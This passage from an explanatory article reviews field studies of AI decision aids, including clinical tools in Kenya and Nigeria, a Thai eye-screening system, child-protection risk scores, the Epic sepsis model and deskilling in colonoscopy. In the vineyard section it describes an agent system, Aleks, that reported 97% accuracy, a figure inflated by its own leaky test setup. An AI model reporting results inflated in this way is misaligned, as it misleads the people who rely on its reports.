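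Outcome measures can also make bad care look better. In the 2025 study, patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If a clinician follows a tool's advice not to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, a disappointed patient may come back a few days later. The trial would count that visit as a failure if the patient still had symptoms and the physicians judged the visit to be related.

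The result also applies specifically to GPT-4o, which newer models had superseded by the time the paper appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for that moment. Clinicians would not necessarily follow more red alerts from a better model, since most of GPT-4o's advice was already sound. A better model could help more by catching what GPT-4o overlooked. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits in which the tool's last check of the treatment had come back green.

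### Reviewers, treating physicians and laboratory tests

Both Kenyan studies relied on physicians who read the record but never met the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared such reviewers with physicians who had examined the same patients, 660 in all, at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently, wrote a separate plan and provided the treatment. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician judged the health worker's two plans without being told which one the AI had influenced.

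For ethical reasons, the health workers ordered no tests and treated nobody, so the AI's advice never affected a patient's care. The study took place in a live setting with real patients but was not a full deployment, and it could not measure patient outcomes. However, it produced two plans for every patient, which allowed a direct comparison without randomising health workers.

In response to the advice, the health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. They said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases and reported an error in only 0.5%. But in a survey at the end, 10 of 18 said the AI's advice had contained errors. During the study they had to give a written explanation when reporting an error, which probably discouraged them from reporting errors.

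The physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often (36% against 38%), but they included useless tests more often (about 10 per 100 patients against 8). The AI may have prevented a few of the most harmful plans, though this could be chance.

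Academic physicians then reviewed the written notes for 59 of these patients, with two reviewers for each. Abaluck and colleagues selected patients for whom the treating physician had judged the original plan very harmful, or had seen a large change between the two plans. The percentages therefore do not describe typical patients, but they do show how the two groups of judges differed:

| Judgement | Reviewers: original plan | Reviewers: revised plan | Treating physicians: original plan | Treating physicians: revised plan |
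|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 63% | 48% | 93% | 90% |
| Risks long-term harm | 20% | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Is the less harmful of the two | 13% | 38% | 41% | 34% |

The reviewers clearly preferred the revised plans, but the treating physicians had no clear preference. With only 59 patients, some of this difference could be chance. The reviewers' estimate of the reduction in errors was 12 percentage points larger than the treating physicians', with a margin of error of about 13 points (treating the two sets of ratings as independent). The two groups differed by 32 points on which plan was less harmful, with a margin of about 27.

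Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to do more about it, and the reviewers valued this more than the treating physicians did. The study does not show which group was right. The reviewers had more training and may have had a better sense of the long-term risk. But the treating physicians had talked to the patients, and may have thought that the blood pressure had little to do with the reason for the visit or that the patient would not keep taking the tablets.

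Physicians who had examined the patient also made mistakes. Research staff offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. About 11% of those in the anaemia analysis had an abnormal result, and the treating physicians had ordered a test for almost none of them. They also missed most of the urinary infections. A plan that closely matched the physician's would have repeated these omissions.

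The laboratory results were mixed. The AI's advice led health workers to drop 31 malaria tests. Thirty would have been negative, so dropping them saved money, but one would have been positive. The advice also led them to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, with only one positive result in each group. About 4% of the added anaemia tests were positive, compared with 11% when every eligible patient with symptoms was tested, so the AI was not picking out the right people. The share of patients whose planned treatment did not fit their test results barely changed. The tests covered only three conditions, and the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare.

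In the dropped malaria case, the AI correctly advised the health worker to make sure the test was positive before giving malaria drugs. The health worker removed the test from the plan but kept the drugs.

To look for a more general explanation, Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the AI's recommendations. The AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random.

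Missing information was part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's, the AI's suggestions about tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have made the plan less like the physician's.

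## Problems that arise at the moment of a live decision

Missing information weakened the AI's advice in the Nigerian study, but other problems can arise at any point in live work, from taking the first note or photograph to carrying out the decision.

### Poor or missing inputs

An example that predates today's language models comes from eye clinics in Thailand. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early, but Thailand had only about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had an image-recognition system that detected this damage with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

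Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. They found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the model required. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject unclear ones, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing images.

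An accuracy score that covers only accepted images leaves all of this out. If a system is right about 95% of the images it accepts but rejects 20% of all images, it gives a correct answer for only 76% of them.

Refusing to judge a blurred image is reasonable, but it burdened patients largely because every refusal led to a referral. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed that rule during the study so that an eye specialist first reviewed the rejected image and the patient's records. This spared some patients a needless journey without any change to the model.

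The system performed well in live use. In the prospective study *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 79% of its reports of disease were correct, compared with 76% for retina specialists. A later Google article, *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, says the system has screened over 200,000 patients.

Written records can be incomplete. During the 2025 study of AI Consult, the error checker in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, staff filed 12 patient safety reports. In three cases, AI Consult could not have helped because the clinician had never entered the necessary details or the patient had left before the end of the visit.

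### Advice that comes too early or too late

Penda launched the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians had to interrupt the visit to click a button and choose which part they wanted feedback on, and someone who doesn't suspect a mistake has little reason to do that. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits. The quality of the advice does not seem to have been the main problem. When Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, it rated 85 of the responses four or five out of five and found none unsafe.

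Penda therefore made the second version run automatically and had to decide when it should check the record. The team first considered running the check when the clinician sends the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, because the record is fairly complete by then and the patient has not yet had the test or the drug. In testing, however, clinicians had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back. A check that ran too soon would have been based on a half-written note. After several attempts, Penda set the tool to check the record whenever the clinician finished an important field and moved to another.

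Even this timing did not work for clinicians who wrote their notes after the consultation. A patient could be collecting medicines before the clinician had entered the prescription, so AI Consult could not check it in time. Penda coached these clinicians to write notes during the visit, which was a major change for some of them.

### Delay

The Thai system had to upload each image for analysis, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

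Penda chose GPT-4o for AI Consult partly because it answered quickly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can do better on difficult medical questions, but Penda decided that speed mattered more. This can be the right choice. Suppose, for illustration, that a slow model detects 97% of dangerous orders and a faster one detects 92%. A benchmark without a time limit would favour the slow model. But if the slow model answers before the clinician has moved on in only 70% of cases, and the faster one does so in 95%, the slow model gives a timely warning for 68% of dangerous orders and the faster one for 87%.

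The chosen model also slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Penda had not seen this in testing and found it when staff visited every clinic to watch clinicians at work. Engineers then rewrote parts of the software and brought the average response time below three seconds.

Clinicians can lose time even when an AI finds no problem. An early design of AI Consult showed nothing when this happened, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. Penda added a green tick to show that they could continue.

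Delay remains a common complaint about newer tools. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a small five-day pilot of an AI assistant for physicians, half of the respondents complained about slow responses, more than complained about anything else. Some of them may also have been among the 38% who found the answers not specific enough.

Acting on advice takes time too. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes for clinicians with AI Consult and 13.0 for those without. Korom and colleagues think clinicians spent the extra time responding to the AI's feedback, since the gap was widest in visits with many checks. If each visit took 3.4 minutes longer, a clinician who saw 20 patients a day would need over an hour more. A study that scores only decision quality would measure the benefit of this extra care but not the longer wait for other patients.

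### Interruptions and oversensitive warnings

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study of interruptions in ordinary programming work. Fifteen professional programmers used an assistant that offered unprompted suggestions for improving their code. They opened 52% of the offers that came just after they had committed code (saved a finished set of changes). They opened only 31% of the offers that came after they had rejected an AI edit, and dismissed 62%. One participant said these offers felt "like advertisement".

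The difference between 52% and 31% has a margin of error of about 17 points, possibly more because the same people account for many of the 229 offers. Timing may explain only part of the difference, since someone who has just rejected an AI edit has a new reason to distrust the next suggestion. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to show the same suggestion at randomly chosen moments.

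AI Consult had a more mechanical problem with interruptions. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was writing notes, acknowledging the alert counted as leaving the notes field. This triggered a check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert, and so on. Penda found the loop in testing and stopped acknowledgements from triggering checks.

Penda also had to decide how serious a problem should be before the tool interrupted. In early tests, AI Consult issued too many red alerts about missing parts of the patient's history. The requests were not unreasonable, but meeting them all would have required clinicians to take and record histories very differently. Penda relaxed this threshold but kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Once the tool was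 in use, clinicians' feedback helped Penda stop it from asking for tests that the clinics could not perform.

The share of warnings that are correct depends on how common dangerous cases are, and benchmarks often contain a much higher proportion of them than real work does. Suppose the prescription assistant gives a warning for 92% of dangerous orders and 5% of safe ones. On a benchmark with 500 of each, it gives 460 correct warnings and 25 false ones, so 95% of its warnings are correct. On a ward where 2% of orders are dangerous, 1,000 orders produce about 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so only 27% are correct.

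If the developer makes the assistant more sensitive, so that it warns about 97% of dangerous orders but also 12% of safe ones, the same 1,000 orders produce 19 correct warnings and 118 false ones. If staff respond by reading only 40% of warnings properly instead of 60%, they properly read about 8 of the correct warnings instead of 11, so the assistant prevents fewer errors even though it detects more.

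This tendency to ignore warnings when too many are unhelpful is called alert fatigue, and it long predates language models. *Project Hermes* (2026), a paper about health predictions from wearable devices, cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts may have been wrong, so the overrides were not necessarily all mistakes.

Forcing people to respond can create new problems. *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulation of psychologists working with AI, reviews research on alerts. It reports that "hard stops", which prevent the user from continuing, often lead to unsafe workarounds. For example, some doctors type "none" into a compulsory allergy field to get past it. A "soft stop" asks for an extra click or a short reason before the user overrides a warning. Such prompts have reduced inappropriate prescribing, but too many cause alert fatigue.

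### Correct advice ignored

Penda measured how often a visit ended with at least one red alert unresolved. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those whose alerts were hidden, so the alerts apparently changed very little. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged most of them good.

It then improved the tool's reliability and began the coaching and the comparisons with colleagues. Many clinicians were surprised by how they ranked. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The clinicians with the most unresolved alerts improved less, and their figures got worse again towards the end.

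Korom and colleagues point out that an unresolved alert can mean that the clinician did not see it, did not read it, or read it and decided against it. The remedies are, respectively, fixing the screen, reducing the number of alerts, and finding out why the clinician disagreed. The measure can also improve without any change in treatment if clinicians rewrite the note until the alert clears.

One safety report describes an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died in the first month, after a visit in which AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because they were not reliably visible then and the software did not yet record acknowledgements. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after hidden alerts had recommended closer examination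 of the heart and lungs. A physician who compared only the AI's advice with the outcome might describe both deaths as failures to follow correct advice, although nobody could have seen the advice in the second case.

### Wrong advice followed or overridden

People can also follow wrong advice. An older study of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides unusually direct evidence of how often this happens in real work. Staff decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from public records. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate cases with the highest predicted risk of a child being removed from the home.

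After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a software fault gave the model some incorrect inputs. For example, a query might return zero when a family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with those they saw.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as requiring approval to dismiss, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators who then visited the families also opened a case more often when the score had been too low. Perhaps staff were less willing to correct the high scores because missing a child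 in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit.

Staff could correct for the software fault without noticing it. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history themselves, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The scores were also usually close to correct. Staff who rely on a summary and never see the original records might do much worse. The county might have found the fault sooner if someone had examined the low-scoring cases that staff chose to investigate anyway.

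*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; updated February 2026) reports a field trial of a similar tool in Colorado, which ran from late 2020 to early 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers first heard the allegation read aloud. For a random half of households, they could then look up a score based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. The score did not reflect the new allegation.

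Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. A combined measure of possible maltreatment was also lower, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). Yet the teams investigated the same share of families overall and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that they spent more of the discussion on matters the score left out, such as recent changes in the family.

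If Grimon and Mills had measured only adherence, they might have concluded that the teams ignored the tool. They estimate from simulations that following the score automatically would have produced worse results. They used simulations because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone.

### Flawed output that helps, and careful output that doesn't

AI work that nobody has to accept or reject on the spot can also be correct without being useful, or useful without being correct. Carvajal Janke, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating human-AI workflows for field research in viticulture*, gave two tasks to Aleks, a system of AI agents, during a research project in Californian vineyards. The project concerned red leaves, which can be a sign of incurable viral disease. Growers want to find infected vines before the disease spreads, but inspecting every vine is expensive.

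For the first task, Aleks took 145 minutes to build a model that predicted which vines would develop red leaves. Aleks reported 97% accuracy, but this figure was unreliable because it had created artificial examples of red-leaf vines before separating the test data from the training data. Half of its test cases had red leaves, compared with 3% of the real cases.

Vineyard staff then inspected the vines in autumn 2025 without seeing the predictions. At its normal cut-off, the model had identified only 32 of the 869 vines with newly recorded red leaves, but its scores could still help staff decide where to look first. In simulations where staff inspected 45% of the vines, searching more closely around each discovery found 86% of the new cases, and adding the model's scores raised this to 94%. The scores mostly helped to choose between blocks of the vineyard, and were little better than chance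 within a block. Nobody followed the simulated routes in practice, so the evidence for the model's usefulness comes from replaying the inspection records.

For the second task, Aleks selected 50 vines for virus testing. Its plan looked methodical, with vines from every range of scores and from all over the vineyard, although some were closer together than intended. In the field, the researchers could test only 41, because the plan did not say what to do when a vine was missing or too young. The plan also required more walking than the researchers' own, because it typically had one vine to a row instead of ten.

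None of the 41 vines in Aleks's plan tested positive, compared with 5 of the 97 in the researchers' plan, which deliberately favoured high-scoring vines. The difference could be luck, since 41 tests would all come back negative about one time in eight if 5% of vines were infected. The instructions also hadn't told Aleks that the aim was to compare infection rates between high- and low-scoring vines. Aleks's plan was therefore of limited use, though negative results also help to test the model. A reviewer at a desk would probably have objected more to the model than to the sampling plan.

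### Do these problems appear only in deployment?

Penda found the awkward timing, the alert loop and the excessive history alerts while testing the second version of AI Consult, before anyone relied on it. But the testers knew the clinics well, and they had learned what to look for from the first version, which clinicians had already used for almost a year.

Kuo and colleagues learned about timing with even less effort. Before the five-day field study, they watched seven programmers use a prototype on familiar projects for about an hour each. The programmers asked for suggestions at natural breaks, such as after a commit. The researchers added that option, then used the field study to measure a preference they already knew about.

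The table sorts the problems by what a test would need in order to reveal them. The sorting is a judgement, and some problems could fit in more than one row.

| What a test needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| Real stakes, patients or colleagues | Reluctance to take back a plan, notes written after the visit, ignored alerts, decisions about a child who may be in danger |
| A laboratory and someone who knows what to reproduce | Dark images, slow connections, many users at once, alert loops, too many false warnings, missing vines |
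| A very large number of cases | Serious harm after an unseen alert, unusual combinations of software faults |

Real stakes and colleagues are hard to imitate because they change what people are willing to do. An actor could play a patient who has just heard the treatment plan, but the clinician would have less to lose by changing the plan. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that hotline staff would treat imaginary calls differently from real ones, but they did not test this. Deliberately showing staff false scores about real children would be unethical, so a laboratory is still the safest place to study how people respond to different errors, even if the results need checking against real work.

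A laboratory can reproduce many of the conditions on the list. Google could have tested its system on photographs taken in a dim room, and Penda could have sent hundreds of requests at once to see how far the tool slowed down. A researcher could remove one vine in six from a map and ask the AI for a plan that still works. These tests are cheap to run, but someone has to think of each condition first, whereas in deployment the system encounters such conditions even if nobody anticipated them.

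Rare problems may occur without any special conditions. Penda's 12 safety reports came from about 40,000 visits, so a user study with 400 simulated visits would probably include no such case, however realistic the simulation was.

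## Problems that arise as people, data and institutions adjust

Finding other problems takes time rather than many cases. A hospital that tries the prescription assistant for a week will not find out whether its doctors will still check doses carefully a year later, or whether the assistant will still work after the laboratory replaces its equipment.

### Changing inputs and habits

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, that can make the system less accurate. In medicine, patients grow older on average, new treatments appear, and hospitals change how they measure and record things, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) mentions an algorithm for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that became much less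 accurate when the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients. Hospitals can easily miss such a decline. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

Sudden drift is easier to notice than gradual drift. If the laboratory starts reporting a kidney test in units that make every number 88 times as large, the prescription assistant may warn about nearly every patient, and someone will complain that morning. If the hospital gradually takes on more kidney patients, the warnings may get worse over a year without any single day looking unusual.

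Users also change their inputs. A doctor who has seen enough warnings knows which phrases in a note trigger them and can leave those phrases out. This may partly explain the fall in AI Consult's red alerts.

The system may shift some work to people who never use it. If the assistant leads doctors to change more orders, pharmacists have more changes to check, but the doctors' ratings and time logs would not include this extra work. Similarly, at the firms that Chen and Stratton examined, colleagues spent longer reviewing code after AI agents were introduced.

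### Predictions that change what they predict

In performative prediction, a prediction influences the outcome it is about. Such a prediction can be self-fulfilling, as when a bank fails because people heard that it would, or self-negating, as when drivers avoid a road because an app forecast a traffic jam there.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the subject, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. Three scholars later replied that an accurate forecast is possible in principle if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. For example, if an app forecasts a jam with probability p, some drivers might stay away, lowering the true probability to 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecast of 80% would then produce a jam only 32% of the time, but a forecast of 50% would be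 correct.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which a developer fits a model to data and the model's use then changes the data. Researchers in this field look for models that perform well on the data that results from their use. The survey also argues that the idea covers people who change their inputs to get a different result.

A medical warning should prevent the event it predicts, so accuracy of this kind is the wrong goal for it. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk have the event. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simple setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for treatment decisions, because its use has not changed any outcomes.

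### How an effective tool can look worse than it is

If 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment and a tool flags 80 of them, its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) is 80%. Suppose doctors treat everyone it flags, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80. The hospital then records 60 patients who deteriorated, including 40 whom the tool had flagged and 20 whom it had missed. Measured sensitivity is 40/60, or 67%.

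In general, if the true sensitivity is s and treatment saves a fraction e of the flagged patients who would have deteriorated,

measured sensitivity = s(1 − e) / (1 − se).

If treatment saved 90% of the correctly flagged patients instead of half, the same tool would appear to catch only 29% of cases. Treatment also makes false alarms look more common. If the tool flagged 160 patients and half of those alerts were correct, treatment that saved half of the 80 correctly flagged patients would leave only 40 who deteriorated, so only a quarter of the alerts would look correct in the log.

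A tool that has really become less accurate can produce the same figure:

| What happened | Flagged patients who deteriorated | Missed patients who deteriorated | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags 80 of 100, treatment saves half | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Tool flags 67 of 100, treatment saves none | 67 | 33 | 67% |

The total number of deteriorations differs between the two rows, but in a real hospital that number also varies with the season, the patients and other changes in care. A developer who assumes the model has drifted may retrain it on the log, where the patients it used to flag now appear to have half their true risk. The new version might then stop flagging them.

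Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction that adds the prevented cases back in:

corrected sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases).

In the example, this gives 1 − 20/(60 + 40), or 80%. Nobody can count the prevented cases directly, so the method estimates them from how many more patients were treated after the tool arrived and how well the treatment works. If all 160 flagged patients were treated only because of the tool, and treatment prevents deterioration in a quarter of them, the treatment prevented 40 cases.

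In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, while uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its value once the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points. The correction depends on knowing how well the treatment works, which is hard to estimate from ordinary records. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, which can make a good treatment look useless, and no test can prove that an analysis has allowed for every such difference between patients. The method also assumes that the tool makes one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influences doctors only through its alerts.

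The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer, then reserves it for patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours are the ones who benefit from the treatment, but they no longer get it because the model predicts that they will die sooner.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survived six months before the policy, and 20 do after it. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive in both periods. A common measure of accuracy is the AUROC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the policy has made the prediction come true. The proof that harmful models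 can pass this test covers only a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, but that is enough to show that a stable or rising AUROC doesn't guarantee that a tool is safe.

### Outcomes known for only some decisions

Sometimes an outcome is missing from the log because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. This is called the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a bank, which finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer, which sees how well candidates work only if it hires them.

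The bank wants to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that an applicant with details X will default. Its records contain outcomes only for approved applicants, so a model trained on them estimates P(Y = 1 | X, approved). *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is a different quantity from the one the bank wants.

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants look identical on paper. Loan officers interview them and approve 600, of whom 30 (5%) default. If the officers are good at their job, perhaps 80 of the 400 they refused would also have defaulted, which would make the default rate for all 1,000 applicants 11%. A model trained on the bank's records would predict 5%, so if the bank replaced the officers with the model, it would have more than twice as many defaults as it expected.

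Based on the records alone, the true default rate could be anywhere from 3% (if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted) to 43% (if all of them would have). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the same problem in comparisons between algorithms and human decision-makers. When the human may have had information that the algorithm lacked, the method can only narrow the answer to a range. An exact answer requires further assumptions, including that the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing.

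Differences between officers can narrow the range. If the bank assigns applicants at random, a strict officer might approve 60 out of 100 and see 3 defaults, while a lenient one approves 80 and sees 6. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 people account for 3 defaults, a rate of 15%. The default rate among the 20 whom both would refuse remains unknown. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach, but calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong.

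### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. A later review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies with more than 900,000 cases and found a similar AUROC of 0.65, though results varied greatly between hospitals.

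Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and set the onset as the time a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when.

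Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the model three times, each time excluding more of its later predictions:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% |
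| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians had ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics, before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its warnings probably reflected what clinicians already suspected. Its predictions before those orders were no better than chance.

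Part of the drop also occurred because less information is available early in a hospital stay. A simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders got worse too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Successful treatment seems unlikely to be the main explanation for the Epic model's poor result, though it could in principle have made the model look bad, as in the example of the 100 patients. Kamran and colleagues note that the 2021 study excluded stays in which the model could have triggered an alert, and its result was almost the same as theirs.

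According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied that organisations with different workflows had published evidence that the model helped patients. A model with a poor AUROC could still help, for example if an alert prompts a busy team to act on a suspicion it already had. Testing this requires comparing patients treated with and without the alerts.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 on predictions made before clinicians had acted. The new version is therefore much better at predicting sepsis before clinicians act, which is where the old one failed. More than 100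 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

The new version still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest that bedside nurses could screen the alerts, which would move the work to them. The new version's score also depends on what evaluators count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction is counted separately.

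The model's own alerts may also have affected the results of the 2026 study. The study's definition of sepsis required an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a patient with a mild infection may count as a correctly predicted case, while a septic patient whom nobody treats does not count as a case. Both errors would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch from the older model, which is somewhat reassuring, but that model had already been issuing alerts at all four sites.

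### Colonoscopy after the introduction of AI

Doctors who work with AI may become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done in the three months after, on days when the AI was off.

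The 19 doctors, who averaged 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, and other things changed between the two. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that a heavier workload could explain the drop. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose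 a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own, and the largest falls were at the two centres that started with the highest rates.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. Their attention may have slipped so much that the AI could not make up for it, but the rate would also have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

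If the loss is real, trials of these tools may overstate their benefit. In the later period, the detection rate was 22.4% on days without AI and 25.3% on days with it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that some of this difference may come from doctors doing worse without AI than they used to.

In a published letter about the study by Budzyń and colleagues, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They argue that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

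A Norwegian study then followed 13 doctors across 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
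| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a growth after removal compared with before was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval is compatible with a modest loss, but not with the odds ratio of 0.69 estimated in Poland.

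Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may fade once the AI is removed. However, the Norwegian study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

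### Designs that can separate these effects

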